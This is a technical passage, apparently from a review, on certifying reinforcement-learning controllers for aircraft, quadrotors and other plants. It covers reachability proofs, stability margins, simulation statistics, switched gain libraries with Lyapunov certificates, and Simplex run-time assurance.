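A controller that acts 50 times a second would need 150 network evaluations to cover 3 s, more than the quadrotor's 50 but fewer than the cart and pole's 500. Such a proof looks feasible with current tools for a model with a few states at one flight condition. The aircraft must also maintain this accuracy afterward. Proving that requires an invariant set, whereas the ARCH-COMP benchmarks only check finite times. The 1.5° limit on heading overshoot has a similar form.

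The number of plant states, the number of control periods and the width of the initial set cause more trouble than the size of the network. They cause trouble even for the cart and pole, which has only four states. The navigation networks have two hidden layers of 64 units, like the chemical-reactor controllers that Agyei and colleagues trained. The benchmarks contain networks of up to about a thousand units, which is enough for many control tasks.

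These methods can partly verify gain margins. An engineer can add the unknown gain to the model as a constant extra state, with an initial range from half to twice its nominal value. A successful proof then shows that the loop settles in time at every gain in that range. This is more than a 6 dB gain margin guarantees, but the proof covers only the chosen starting states and duration. The model can also include a delay of a whole number of sampling periods by storing past control signals as further states. These methods do not calculate phase margin or bandwidth, which describe the response to sine waves.

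All the reachability proofs depend on the plant equations. The airplane benchmark sets the mass, the moments of inertia and gravity to 1 and lets the network command forces and moments directly, so even a successful proof would not have applied to any real aircraft. Only the unicycle includes an external disturbance, of at most 0.0001, and JuliaReach treats it as an unknown constant instead of letting it vary over time. Realistic uncertainty in mass, aerodynamics and wind would enlarge every reachable set, and some of the proofs in the table would probably fail.

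Small modelling choices, such as how often the controller updates its output, can reverse a result. The single pendulum starts at an angle between 1.0 and 1.175 rad and must be between 0 and 1 rad from 0.5 s to 1 s. Three tools proved that it meets this requirement with a controller that updates every 0.05 s. The fourth, immrax, can only analyse a network that acts continuously, and under that assumption the pendulum misses the deadline from one corner of the initial set. Both results are correct for their own model, so an applicant has to show that the timing in the analysis matches that of the actual computer.

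Falsification doesn't need the model's equations, only the ability to run it, so an engineer can apply it to a detailed simulator that no reachability tool could handle, or to the real controller hardware connected to a simulated plant. If a command causes a violation, the engineer can then replay it on the real system, where that is safe, to find out whether the fault lies in the controller or the simulator.

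## Simulation studies of learned and classical controllers

Most published evidence about learned controllers comes from simulation. Researchers simulate the closed loop with the learned controller and compare its response with the response under a classical controller. A simulation can include noise, delays and actuator limits that a proof would leave out, but the conclusions depend on which runs, simulator and classical controller the researchers choose.

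### Four algorithms against one classical controller

Agyei and colleagues compared four RL algorithms (DDPG, TD3, PPO and TD-MPC2) with a linear-quadratic-integral (LQI) controller. The first section describes DDPG. TD3 modifies DDPG by training two critics and using the lower of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate future rewards. PPO limits how far each update can change the policy. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the plant and plans with it. Every policy received the plant's full state and the accumulated error, and its reward was the negative of the LQI cost. The researchers trained each policy from five random seeds and reported the best result.

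Three of the four plants existed only in simulation. The first is a chemical reactor whose output initially moves in the wrong direction after a step. The second is a pair of masses joined by a spring, in which the controller pushes one mass to position the other. The third is the steering of an underwater vehicle with nonlinear drag.

| | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
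| Reactor: settling time | 7.7 s | 6.1 s | 3.3 s | 5.5 s | 8.1 s |
| Reactor: overshoot | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 12.6% | 34.5% |
| Reactor: gain margin (no unit given) | 40 | 2.14 | 2.51 | 1.90 | 1.83 |
| Reactor: delay margin | 1.70 s | 1.61 s | 1.58 s | 0.90 s | 0.70 s |
| Spring: settling time | 5.7 s | 10.7 s | 7.9 s | 7.7 s | 8.3 s |
| Spring: overshoot | 11.2% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 8.8% | 6.4% |
| Spring: gain margin | 21.2 dB | 1.4 dB | 2.9 dB | 2.0 dB | 2.5 dB |
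| Spring: delay margin | 0.17 s | 0.25 s | 0.52 s | 0.35 s | 0.48 s |
| Vehicle: settling time | 6.6 s | 4.5 s | 2.8 s | 3.9 s | 3.5 s |
| Vehicle: overshoot | 5.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 9.9% | 3.9% |
| Vehicle: gain margin (no unit given) | 25.3 | 16.2 | 15.9 | 16.5 | 13.3 |
| Vehicle: delay margin | 0.69 s | 0.35 s | 0.32 s | 0.38 s | 0.42 s |

On the reactor, TD3 settled in less than half the time of the LQI controller, with almost no overshoot. On the spring, the LQI controller settled first, while TD3 had the least overshoot and used less than a third of the control effort. But the learned controllers would become unstable if the loop gain rose by 18% to 39%. Their gain margins are all below 3 dB, the smallest nonzero gain margin in the military table. This is consistent with their reward, which does not include margins.

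The longer delay margins on the spring do not contradict this, because a controller with a lower crossover frequency can tolerate more delay even if its phase margin is smaller.

The reactor result is weaker evidence for learning than it looks. For a linear plant without actuator limits, the LQI controller by definition minimises the cost. A faster learned controller therefore either scores worse on that cost or was trained on a slightly different cost, for example because RL discounts future rewards.

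The LQI settling time also depends on an arbitrary choice of states. Agyei and colleagues weighted all states equally (Q = 10I, R = 1) on every plant, to avoid tuning that would favour the classical controller. But they specify the reactor by its transfer function, which does not determine the states. With these weights, a continuous-time LQI controller settles in about 3.5 s, with 0.3% overshoot, if the states are chosen using controllable canonical form, and in about 27 s using observable canonical form. Both forms are standard. The reported time is 7.7 s, and the faster version would almost match TD3.

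### Where the gain margins came from

Agyei and colleagues say they computed the margins "from the open-loop transfer function", but do not explain how they got one for a neural network. They could have linearised each policy at its equilibrium, fitted a transfer function to simulated signals, or raised the gain in simulation until the loop became unstable, as Sarhadi recommends. For a nonlinear policy these methods can give different margins, because the gain margin can depend on signal size, as it did for the ReLU network in the section on linearisation.

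The paper also gives no unit for the reactor's gain margins, though it defines gain margin in decibels. TD3's 2.51 would meet a 6 dB requirement if it is a plain factor, which equals 8 dB, but would fall far short if it is already in decibels.

A continuous-time LQI controller that measures every state has an unlimited upper gain margin at the plant's input, but the reported margins are finite, which raises doubts about them. Sampling could explain the difference, as could breaking the loop somewhere other than the plant's input.

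The learned controllers' margins on the spring are also surprisingly small given their step responses. For a gain margin of a factor g, the gain of L/(1+L) at the phase crossover is 1/(g − 1), which is 5.6 for DDPG's 1.4 dB. A resonance that strong usually causes severe ringing, but DDPG overshot by only 2.6%. This is possible, because a controller that measures every state can keep a resonance from showing in the step response.

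An engineer should not compare these margins with a certification requirement until the method is known. The results are still a reason to measure margins separately, because the controller with the least overshoot on the spring also had a reported gain margin below 3 dB.

### The underwater vehicle at its limits

Agyei and colleagues then made the vehicle's task harder by using a larger command, limiting the rudder's angle and speed, adding a resonance absent from the policies' training, and applying a disturbance at 15 s and sensor noise at 20 s. The LQI controller became unstable because of windup, in which the accumulated error keeps growing while the actuator is at its limit. All four learned controllers remained stable. Their overshoot was 20% to 58% and they took 18 to 25 s to settle, though the late disturbance and noise may account for part of that time.

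The standard remedy for windup is to stop or reduce the accumulation while the actuator is saturated, but the LQI controller had no such protection. In a very similar test with a linear model of the same vehicle, Sarhadi compared DDPG with two classical controllers that allowed for the rudder's limits. One was a simple three-parameter controller with anti-windup. The other used model predictive control (MPC), which repeatedly optimises the control signal over a predicted future.

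| | Settling time | Overshoot | Gain margin (no unit given) | Delay margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple controller with anti-windup | 2.8 s | 1.0% | 3.5 | 0.19 s |
| MPC with actuator limits | 3.8 s | 3.1% | 4.0 | 1.95 s |
| DDPG | 5.6 s | 9.0% | 18.0 | 0.41 s |

Without anti-windup, the simple controller was unstable, the worst result in this test. Adding anti-windup, which takes one extra parameter, made it the fastest and most accurate controller. DDPG, the learned controller, still tolerated by far the largest gain increase. Agyei and colleagues caution that their test does not show an advantage over dedicated robust control methods.

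### From simulation to a small quadrotor

The fourth plant was the altitude of a Crazyflie, a 27 g quadrotor. The training model contained only a mass moving vertically under thrust and gravity. The researchers then flew the policies on the real quadrotor, commanding it to climb to 0.5 m, then to 1 m, and return to 0.5 m.

| | LQI | DDPG | TD3 | PPO | TD-MPC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise time in simulation | 0.23 s | 0.20 s | 0.25 s | 0.30 s | 0.21 s |
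| Rise time in flight | 0.30 s | 0.64 s | 0.62 s | 0.60 s | 0.80 s |
| Settling time in simulation | 4.9 s | 2.9 s | 2.6 s | 4.1 s | 3.3 s |
| Settling time in flight | 3.6 s | 3.5 s | 3.0 s | 4.3 s | 4.0 s |
| Overshoot in simulation | 17% | 33% | 38% | 50% | 43% |
| Overshoot in flight | 30% | 29% | 22% | 24% | 23% |

All five controllers completed the sequence, which is encouraging given such a crude model. The simulation predicted settling times to within about 27% but predicted overshoot poorly. The LQI and DDPG controllers overshot least in simulation and most in flight, and the one with the lowest simulated overshoot had the highest overshoot on the real aircraft.

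Agyei and colleagues suggest that actuator limits, sensor noise and aerodynamic effects restrained the more aggressive policies. They report one value per controller, but not the number of flights, the variation between flights, or the quadrotor's stability margins. They conclude that the learned controllers do not significantly outperform simple state feedback with integral action on standard regulation tasks.

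Evaluating a policy took less than 0.1 ms, which is negligible compared with the delay margins in the first table.

### Training for a chosen step response

A designer can also change the reward until the step response has the desired shape. *A Heuristic Approach for Performance Tuning in RL-based Quadrotor Control* (Lagos Suarez, Saradagi and colleagues, 2026) does this for a simulated Crazyflie whose network sets all four motor speeds directly. The goals were little or no overshoot, a steady-state error below 2%, and a choice of three response speeds. The fast policy had to settle sooner than a baseline and the slow policy later, with no required settling time in seconds.

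In the baseline reward, the part for horizontal distance d from the target is proportional to

0.6·e^(−0.5d²) + 0.4·e^(−20d²).

The first term still rewards progress far from the target, while the second rewards accuracy and is significant only near it. For the fast policy, the designers changed 0.5 to 4, which reduces the first term at a distance of 1 m from 0.36 to 0.01. The policy therefore receives little of this reward until it gets closer. Another term penalises abrupt changes in the motor commands.

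The designers also ended a training run early if the quadrotor broke certain limits. Ending a run deprives the policy of all the reward it could still have earned, so it learns to stay within the limits. Raising the speed limit from 0.8 to 1.0 let the fast policy move more quickly, and lowering it to 0.2 made the slow policy gentler.

Lagos Suarez and colleagues then tested each policy in 100 simulated flights of 10 s, starting from random positions and attitudes. They report that all flights met the expectations for settling time and steady-state errors stayed within 2%. At least 75% of flights had no overshoot in position, but some did, and overshoot in yaw was larger.

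Training a policy with limits does not guarantee that it will stay within them in service. If the speed limit is in metres per second, the slow policy could cover at most 2 m in a trial without exceeding it. More than a fifth of the possible starting positions are farther than that from the target, so if the policy settled in every trial, it must have exceeded its training limit in some of them. The study measured no stability margins and included no real flights.

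### What a number of successful runs can prove

Suppose each run has the same probability p of failure, independently of the others. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 95% confidence, an engineer can rule out any p for which this is below 0.05, so the upper limit is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0. One hundred runs without a failure therefore support a failure rate below 3%. A single failure in 100 runs raises the limit to about 4.7%.

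Supporting a failure rate of one in a billion would take three billion runs without a failure. With 10-second trials, that is about 950 years of simulated flight. The FAA's figure for extremely improbable failures is per flight hour, so supporting it would take three billion simulated hours, or about 340,000 years.

Fast simulators make even billions of trials or flight hours conceivable. Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues (2025), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, simulated thousands of quadrotors at once on a single graphics processor, at about 175,000 steps per second. If each step is one update of a 50 Hz controller, simulated flight time accumulates 3,500 times faster than real time. At that rate, three billion 10 s trials would take about 100 days. Three billion flight hours would take about 98 years on one processor, or five weeks on 1,000.

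The simulator's accuracy would be the greater obstacle. If there is even a one-in-a-thousand chance that the simulator omits an effect that makes the real control loop unstable, three billion successful runs cannot support a claim that the real aircraft's probability of failure is one in a billion.

The calculation also requires the engineer to fix the controller and the test conditions in advance. If some runs fail and the engineer retrains the controller until they succeed, the engineer needs a fresh set of runs to support the claim.

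The limit applies only to the distribution from which the engineer drew the runs. Suppose a controller always fails in a type of gust that occurs in one test run in 1,000. A test of 100 runs has a 90% chance of missing the problem. If such gusts occur in 5% of real flights, the controller fails in 5% of them, although the test supported a limit of 3%. Falsification tools search for such cases directly, but they do not estimate how often these cases occur in service.

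### How much the simulator matters

Kunapuli and colleagues measured how a mismatch between the training and test simulators affects a learned controller and a classical one. The classical controller was a geometric controller, a standard quadrotor design with separate loops for position and attitude. They tuned both controllers in a simulator that modeled only rigid-body motion, then tested them in one that also modeled motor dynamics and saturation.

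| Tuned or trained in | Position error, RL | Position error, geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| The realistic simulator | 0.16 m | 0.18 m |
| The simple simulator | 0.86 m | 0.23 m |

The errors are root-mean-square averages over 1,000 runs along a curved path. The learned controller did slightly better than the geometric controller when its training matched the test, but its error grew more than fivefold when training left out the motors. The geometric controller's error grew by about a quarter.

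The learned controller handled changes in the plant's parameters much better. When mass, inertia and thrust varied randomly over a 20% range, its error was 0.12 m even when trained without such variation, compared with 0.16 m for the geometric controller. Robustness to different parameters therefore does not imply robustness to missing dynamics. A margin against unmodelled lag covers some of the risk from missing dynamics, but Kunapuli and colleagues report only rewards and tracking errors.

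### Weaknesses in how researchers compare controllers

RL training automatically tunes thousands of parameters for the exact task, while researchers often tune the classical controller by hand for a different task. Kunapuli and colleagues examined four earlier RL studies that included a geometric controller. None of the studies tuned it for the task's objective or on the type of path used in the test. To follow a moving target well, this controller also needs information about how the path will continue. Three studies did not provide that information, and the fourth implemented that part poorly.

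Kunapuli and colleagues instead tuned the geometric controller's eight gains automatically, using the RL reward, and most of RL's apparent advantage disappeared. On an ordinary quadrotor, the learned controller scored 14.2 out of 15 and the geometric controller 13.4. With an arm attached, the geometric controller scored slightly higher, 13.8 to 13.6. The learned controller corrected large errors faster but kept a small steady-state error. It therefore looks better when error is averaged over a short test, while the geometric controller looks better over a long one.

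Whether a classical controller includes integral action can decide how a learned controller compares with it. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) concerns a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnets. The controllers had to bring the plasma's position within 5 mm of its target, on a different discharge from the one used for their design. A conventional controller with integral action settled in 77 ms. A linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) settled in 79 ms with integral action but never settled without it, so almost any learned controller would have looked excellent if compared only with the plain LQR.

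The learned and classical controllers in a comparison may also receive different information. In *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025), a drone balances a ball. The learned controller succeeded in every trial, while a conventional controller succeeded in 61% with a loose limit on the drone's vertical speed. With a tight limit, the conventional controller performed about as well, but its commands oscillated rapidly. Judging by the title, part of the learned controller's advantage may come from the richer measurements it receives, not from learning itself.

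Agyei and colleagues list ten earlier works on RL for control and the measures each used. Two of those works used settling time, and none used a gain, phase or delay margin. Agyei and colleagues do not report phase margin or bandwidth for their own controllers, so an engineer cannot check them against the phase requirements in the military table.

Control effort is just as easy to overlook. *Investigating Missile Feedback Control* (2026) describes a learned missile autopilot with very little overshoot but excessive control effort, which comparing step responses alone would not have revealed.

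*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation* (2026) uses the ν-gap, a distance between two linear plants that runs from 0 to 1. A theorem guarantees that a linear controller stabilises both plants if its robustness margin for one of them is larger than the gap. A 50 s delay causes a gap of 0.63 for the stable plant. An earlier conference study reported a larger robustness figure, 0.79, but the 2026 paper does not treat it as a certified margin for its DDPG policy because the theorem requires a verified margin for a specific linear controller.

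**Training seeds.** The same algorithm can produce a good controller from one random seed and a poor one from another. By the formula above, five successful training runs show only that the failure rate is below 45%. *React to Surprises* found that ordinary neural policies did not reliably become stable across many random initialisations, even after a search for the best learning rate. It acknowledges that longer training or more tuning might have helped.

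Reporting only the best of five seeds overstates an algorithm's typical performance, though often only moderately. On the underwater vehicle, TD3's best controller settled in 2.8 s, while the average over five seeds was 3.5 s with a standard deviation of 0.8 s. Choosing the best network is legitimate for certification because the applicant seeks approval for one frozen controller, not the algorithm. The final tests must then use different runs from those used to choose the network.

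Averages over seeds can also hide failures. For TD-MPC2, Agyei and colleagues report an average settling time of 1.63 s with a standard deviation of 2.41 s, and an average rise time of 1.55 s that hardly varied. A controller cannot settle before it has risen, so every settling time should be at least about 1.55 s, and times that average 1.63 s could not then vary that much. Some seeds were probably recorded as settling in almost no time, perhaps because the program returned zero when the output never settled.

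### Tasks where learning has a clearer advantage

Classical methods already work well on standard step tests with nearly linear plants, so RL has little room to improve on them. The case for RL is stronger when the task is fast or the plant is far from any condition where a linear model applies.

Kunapuli and colleagues found such a task even with their carefully tuned baseline. A simulated quadrotor with an arm had to catch a thrown ball. With about 2 s to reach it, the geometric controller caught 97% of the balls and the best learned controller 99%. With 1.1 s, they caught 37% and 100%. Another learned controller, which received the same state measurements as the geometric controller, caught 75%. Better information therefore explains only part of the difference. Kunapuli and colleagues suggest that the geometric controller's separate position and attitude loops limit how quickly it can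 move the arm.

Recovery from a flat spin is a more extreme case. The aircraft rotates almost horizontally with its wings stalled, and the elevator has little effect. Sayyed, Konar and Sinha (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario*, trained a PPO policy on a nonlinear model of an F-18 research aircraft. The simulated spin has an angle of attack of 71°, far outside the range of a linear model for normal flight. They first rewarded the policy for slowing the rotation and, once the rotation rates fell below 0.17 rad/s, also for reaching the target angle of attack.

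The policy stopped the spin and brought the aircraft to its target angle of attack, losing about 4,000 feet of altitude. Sayyed and colleagues compared it with a sliding-mode controller, an established nonlinear design and a more suitable baseline than a linear controller. They judged the policy's performance satisfactory.

The policy's commands to the control surfaces switched rapidly back and forth because the reward did not penalise fast changes. A real actuator might not follow them. The study reports no stability margins and no success rate over a range of spins, so it shows that recovery is possible in the model but not how reliable it is.

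## Restricting what is learned so that established methods apply

An engineer can avoid certifying a free-form network by restricting what the network does. The network can set the gains of a classical controller, choose from a list of gains, add a correction to a proven controller, or run the plant only while a monitor allows it. The proof or margin calculation then depends on a limit on the network's output, and holds for any output within that limit. Each design gives up some performance, and the designs differ in which certification criteria they preserve.

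### Learning only the gains

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) describes a design for heating and ventilation in which a network observes the loop's response and returns new gains to a conventional controller. The controller still computes the control signal, so the network never commands an actuator. Classical adaptive control can also adjust gains, but it learns by comparing the output with a reference model, whereas an RL tuner learns from a reward.

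While the gains stay constant, the controller is linear, so each set of gains has ordinary stability margins, bandwidth and step response. In the antenna example with actuator lag, the loop meets a requirement of 6 dB gain margin and 45° phase margin for any gain up to 0.93. If software clips the network's output to that range, every gain the loop can use meets the requirement.

When a controller has several gains, the acceptable combinations can form an irregular region, so checking only the extremes of each gain is not enough. Building controllers rarely use the derivative term, which leaves two gains to map. Gaudet's missile autopilot has six in each of its pitch and yaw channels. Testing ten values of each gain would require a million checks per channel at every flight condition, which is still practical because each check is a short linear calculation.

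Gaudet's comparison suggests how much accuracy is lost by restricting what is learned. In simulations with moderate aerodynamic uncertainty, the conventional autopilot met the accuracy target in 70% of runs, the version with learned gains in 80%, and a network with full control in 95%. With the gain limits that Gaudet proposes, the version with learned gains could go through much the same certification as current autopilots. However, the simulations used a fixed limit that did not come from a margin calculation, so the controller that reached 80% may not meet a given margin requirement. A limit based on margins could lower that figure.

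*Reinforcement Learning Based Prediction of PID Controller Gains for Quadrotor UAVs* (2025) also confines the gains to an interval centred on hand-tuned values. It reports difficulty linearising the quadrotor with the design software. Without a linear model, staying near hand-tuned gains is a sensible precaution, but it does not establish a margin.

Margins calculated at constant gains also leave out the effect of the tuner changing the gains as the measurement changes. If the controller computes u = k(y)·y, where the gain k depends on the measurement y, the slope of u with respect to y is k + y·dk/dy. Suppose that in a steady turn y is 10, k is 1, and k rises by 0.1 for each unit of y. The true slope is 2 rather than 1, so the constant-gain analysis overstates the upper gain margin by 6 dB. An engineer can avoid this error by linearising the tuner and controller together, but linearisation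 does not reveal a separate problem that arises when the tuner changes the gains quickly.

### Choosing from a library with one certificate

Two gain sets that are stable on their own can be unstable when a network switches between them. Consider two closed loops, ẋ = A₁x and ẋ = A₂x, where

A₁ = [−0.2, −2; 1, −0.2] and A₂ = [−0.2, −1; 2, −0.2],

with semicolons between rows as before. In both loops, the state spirals in to zero and its amplitude decays as e^(−0.2t). The first spiral is stretched horizontally by a factor of √2, and the second vertically by the same factor.

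If the state starts on the vertical axis, the first loop carries it to the horizontal axis in 1.11 s. The stretching multiplies its distance from zero by 1.41 and the damping multiplies it by 0.80, so it ends up 13% farther out. If the network then switches to the second loop, the state returns to the vertical axis and moves another 13% outward. Switching every 1.11 s therefore doubles the distance about every 6 s.

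A common Lyapunov function rules this out. For a library of linear loops ẋ = Aᵢx, the engineer looks for a single positive definite matrix P such that

AᵢᵀP + PAᵢ ≺ 0 for every i,

where ≺ 0 means that all eigenvalues are negative. The function V = xᵀPx then falls whichever loop is active. It does not jump at a switch, because the state is continuous and V is the same function before and after. The state therefore moves to ever smaller values of V, in any order of switching and at any speed.

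Finding P means solving a semidefinite program, as in the stability proofs for networks described earlier. A failed search does not prove that switching is unsafe. Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, describes a pair of linear loops that is stable under any switching but has no common quadratic function. *On Path-Complete Lyapunov Functions* (2017) notes that the general problem is undecidable, so any practical test of this kind will reject some safe libraries.

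*Stability Verification for Switched Systems using Neural Multiple Lyapunov Functions* (Huang, Li and Yin, 2026) uses a less restrictive condition. Each loop has its own Lyapunov function, and the controller may switch only where the new loop's function has a lower value than the old one's. For the two loops above, V₁ = x₁² + 2x₂² and V₂ = 2x₁² + x₂² are suitable. They allow a switch from the first loop to the second only where |x₁| < |x₂|, which excludes the switch on the horizontal axis. This condition accepts more gain sets, but the network can no longer switch at arbitrary times.

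In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*, Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) built a library with a common function for a simulated quadcopter. The controller first uses the model to cancel the aircraft's nonlinearities, leaving a linear system with 14 error variables. The library contains 81 gain vectors, one for each combination of three speed settings per direction of motion and three for yaw, and all share the same P. Every 0.1 s, a network with two hidden layers of 256 units picks one of them.

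The proof also allows for a moving reference. If r̄ is a limit on the fourth derivative of the reference position, every gain vector satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −α‖z‖² + βr̄²,

where z is the vector of errors, and α and β are the same for the whole library. On the boundary of a large enough level set of V, the first term outweighs the second, so no trajectory can cross it outward. Tsai and colleagues choose a level set that lies inside the permitted range of every error. The quadcopter then stays within those ranges whatever the network chooses, even during random exploration in training.

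They compared the network with a fixed controller that always used the middle gains. They also trained a second network on a library with a wider spread of gains. Each of the library's 81 gain vectors was stable on its own, but the search found no P common to all of them. The quadcopter had to be within 10 cm of its destination and moving at no more than 0.2 m/s by 3.66 s, and then hover.

| Condition | Fixed gains: safe / on time | Certified library: safe / on time | Uncertified library: safe / on time |
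|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| Wind of 2 m/s | 100% / 100% | 100% / 82% | 100% / 100% |
| Wrong mass, inertia and actuator strength | 100% / 20% | 100% / 22.5% | 100% / 6.5% |
| Sensing delay of 60 ms | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 2% / 81.5% |
| Wind, noise, delay and model errors together | 100% / 10% | 100% / 12.5% | 0% / 0% |

The certified library reduced the average hover error from 13.3 to 10.9 mm under nominal conditions, but made arrival only 0.009 s earlier. In the wind, it met the deadline less often than the fixed gains did.

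The result with the 60 ms delay may overstate the certificate's benefit, because the libraries also differ in speed. The fastest setting in the uncertified library responds 1.6 times as fast as the middle one, compared with 1.2 times in the certified library. Speeding up a loop of this kind by some factor divides its delay margin by that factor but leaves its gain and phase margins unchanged. No policy stayed safe with a delay of 100 ms, so the middle gains probably tolerate between 60 and 100 ms. The fastest uncertified gains would then tolerate between 38 and 63 ms, so a 60 ms delay could make them unstable even without switching.

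The certificate applies to the exact model, without delay or actuator saturation. It bounds how far each error can grow, including overshoot, but does not directly give stability margins. Each gain vector has its own margins while it is active, but these do not cover switching between vectors.

The method could be extended to prove a gain margin under switching. The matrix inequality is linear in the loop gain, so if it holds at half and at twice the nominal gain, it holds at every gain between them. A single P that satisfies the resulting 162 inequalities would prove a 6 dB gain margin for any order of switching, provided all the inputs change by the same factor. It is not known whether such a P exists for this library. The certificate also implies an upper limit on settling time, because V must shrink at a minimum rate once the reference stops moving. Tsai and colleagues do not calculate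 that limit, and it could be much longer than the actual settling time.

### Adding a bounded learned correction

A network can also add a correction to the output of a controller that already has a proof. If the original loop is linear and stable, limiting the size of the correction also limits its effect on the loop's output. The largest possible effect is the size limit multiplied by the integral of the absolute value of the impulse response from the correction to the loop's output.

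For the antenna motor with actuator lag, this integral is 1.7. If software clips the correction to the equivalent of 0.1° of pointing error, the network can move the antenna by at most 0.17°, whatever it outputs. After a 10° step, the overshoot is at most 27% instead of 25%. The antenna settles to within 2% in at most 7.5 s instead of 4.4 s, because the linear part of the response must now come within 0.03° of the target. The output also stays bounded under any change of gain or delay that the original loop tolerates. However, a correction this small cannot improve the response much.

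*Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (Sayyed and Sinha, 2026) gives the network a much larger role. The learned policy supplies the main command, and a sliding-mode controller corrects it. The task is the same as in the previous section, recovering an F-18 model from a spin.

For each controlled angle, with tracking error e, the sliding-mode controller tries to hold the quantity

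s = ė + λ₁e + λ₂∫e dt

at zero. While s is zero, the error obeys ë + λ₁ė + λ₂e = 0, a second-order equation whose settling time and damping the designer chooses. The difficult part is to prove that s reaches zero despite the learned command. With c as the strength of the correction, K and ε as its gains, and d as the outside disturbance, s changes according to

ds/dt = −c(K√|s| + ε)·sign(s) + δ + d.

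The term δ is the difference between the learned command and an ideal one, multiplied by the effectiveness of the control surfaces. If ū limits the learned command, ū* limits the ideal one and ḡ limits the effectiveness, then |δ| is at most δ̄ = ḡ(ū + ū*). With d̄ as a limit on the disturbance, the Lyapunov function V = s²/2 satisfies

dV/dt ≤ −cK|s|^(3/2) − (cε − δ̄ − d̄)·|s|.

So s shrinks to zero if cε > δ̄ + d̄. The proof depends on the network only through ū, and the inequality would also hold for an untrained network.

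A tighter limit on the learned command shortens the time within which s is guaranteed to reach zero. Suppose c, ε and ḡ are all 1, the ideal command never exceeds 0.3 and the disturbance never exceeds 0.2. With a limit of 0.3 on the learned command, δ̄ is 0.6 and s falls by at least 0.2 per second, so it goes from 1 to zero within 5 s. A limit of 0.15 shortens this to 2.9 s. With a limit of 0.5, the two sides of the condition are equal and the guarantee no longer holds. The designer could restore it by raising ε, but a larger ε makes the control surfaces switch back and forth more violently.

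In principle, this design guarantees a settling time equal to the time s takes to reach zero plus the settling time of the second-order equation. It does not give linear margins, because the correction jumps when s changes sign, so an engineer cannot linearise the controller at its target.

The simulated controller does not fully match the proof. The simulations switch the correction off, with c = 0, whenever all the angle errors are below about 3°, and the condition cε > δ̄ + d̄ then cannot hold. The aircraft therefore relies on the unproved network close to the target, where settling time and steady-state error matter most. Sayyed and Sinha argue, from what they observed in training, that the mismatch stays small in this region. The theorem also leaves out the limits on control-surface movement, although the aircraft model includes them.

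The combined controller recovered the aircraft almost as fast as the learned policy alone and with smoother commands, while the sliding-mode controller alone took 8 to 10 s longer. The correction also steadied a partly trained policy that oscillated without it. Over 1,000 random starting conditions, the average final error in angle of attack was about 0.2°. These tests varied the starting state but not the aircraft, and the fully trained policy came from a single training run.

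### Switching to a verified backup

In the Simplex architecture, the network has full control until a monitor detects that the plant is close to a dangerous state. A switch then hands control to a simple backup controller. Seto and colleagues proposed the name in 1998 for a way to upgrade control software safely while it was running. In 2001, Sha described an aerospace use as "using simplicity to control complexity". The general term for such protection is run-time assurance.

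*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that designers might prefer Simplex to the alternatives because filters that adjust each command can make it chatter, blends of two controllers are hard to certify, and calculating reachable sets in service takes too much computing power for many devices. Simplex instead needs an accurate description of the states from which the backup can recover. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) adds that engineers have to design the switching rule separately for each system.

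*Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich et al., 2025) sets out what the designer has to show, using the example of a delivery robot that must stay within 1 m of its path on a pavement. An RL policy steers the robot, with a conventional path-following controller as the backup.

**The backup must have a known safe set.** The designer starts with the backup's region of attraction. Jäger and colleagues remove the states that break a safety limit, but that is not enough, because the system might still pass through a forbidden state as the backup brings it back. For example, the antenna loop swings 2.5° past the target when it returns from a 10° error, so it would hit an obstacle 2° past the target. The remaining set must therefore be invariant under the backup. The designer uses this invariance to prove that the transient after a switch is acceptable. The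 set must also account for any memory in the backup, such as an accumulated error, unless the software resets it at the switch.

**The monitor must act early enough.** Jäger and colleagues predict the state one control period ahead and switch to a backup controller if the prediction lies outside the safe set. Consider the unstable plant ẋ = x + u, with u between −1 and 1. A backup can recover from any x between −1 and 1. If the switch comes 0.1 s after the measurement and the network pushes outward at full strength in the meantime, x can grow from 0.81 to 1. The monitor must therefore switch at 0.81. With a delay of 0.3 s, the threshold falls to 0.48, and sensor error lowers it further.

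**Returning control to the network must be safe too.** Jäger and colleagues keep the backup active for a minimum dwell time so that its transient can die out. For the two spiralling loops in the switching example, holding each for more than 1.73 s is enough, because the damping then outweighs the factor of √2. But this argument holds only if both loops are stable, and a learned controller comes with no proof of stability. The network could push the plant to the threshold after every return, in which case the system would stay within the safe set but alternate between the two controllers forever without settling.

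The standards organisation ASTM published a framework for such systems in 2017 and revised it in 2021 as F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems*. The standard mainly concerns uncrewed aircraft but may also apply to parts of crewed ones. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, explain it in *ASTM F3269*. At each operating point of the learned function, the applicant needs a monitor that can detect the function's misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing at some point, the applicant must develop it or prohibit operation there.

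The monitor, switch and recovery function need the level of development assurance that the learned function's job requires. The network itself does not, and the developer may be able to update it later with little change to the approval. A later section covers how authorities treat such monitors.

Nagarajan and colleagues warn that people can easily mistake run-time assurance for a way to certify a complex flight controller. Run-time assurance keeps the whole operation safe by limiting what the controller can do. In one of their examples, a cargo aircraft ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, so that it does not come down on a populated area. This protects people on the ground but is unrelated to how well the controller flies.

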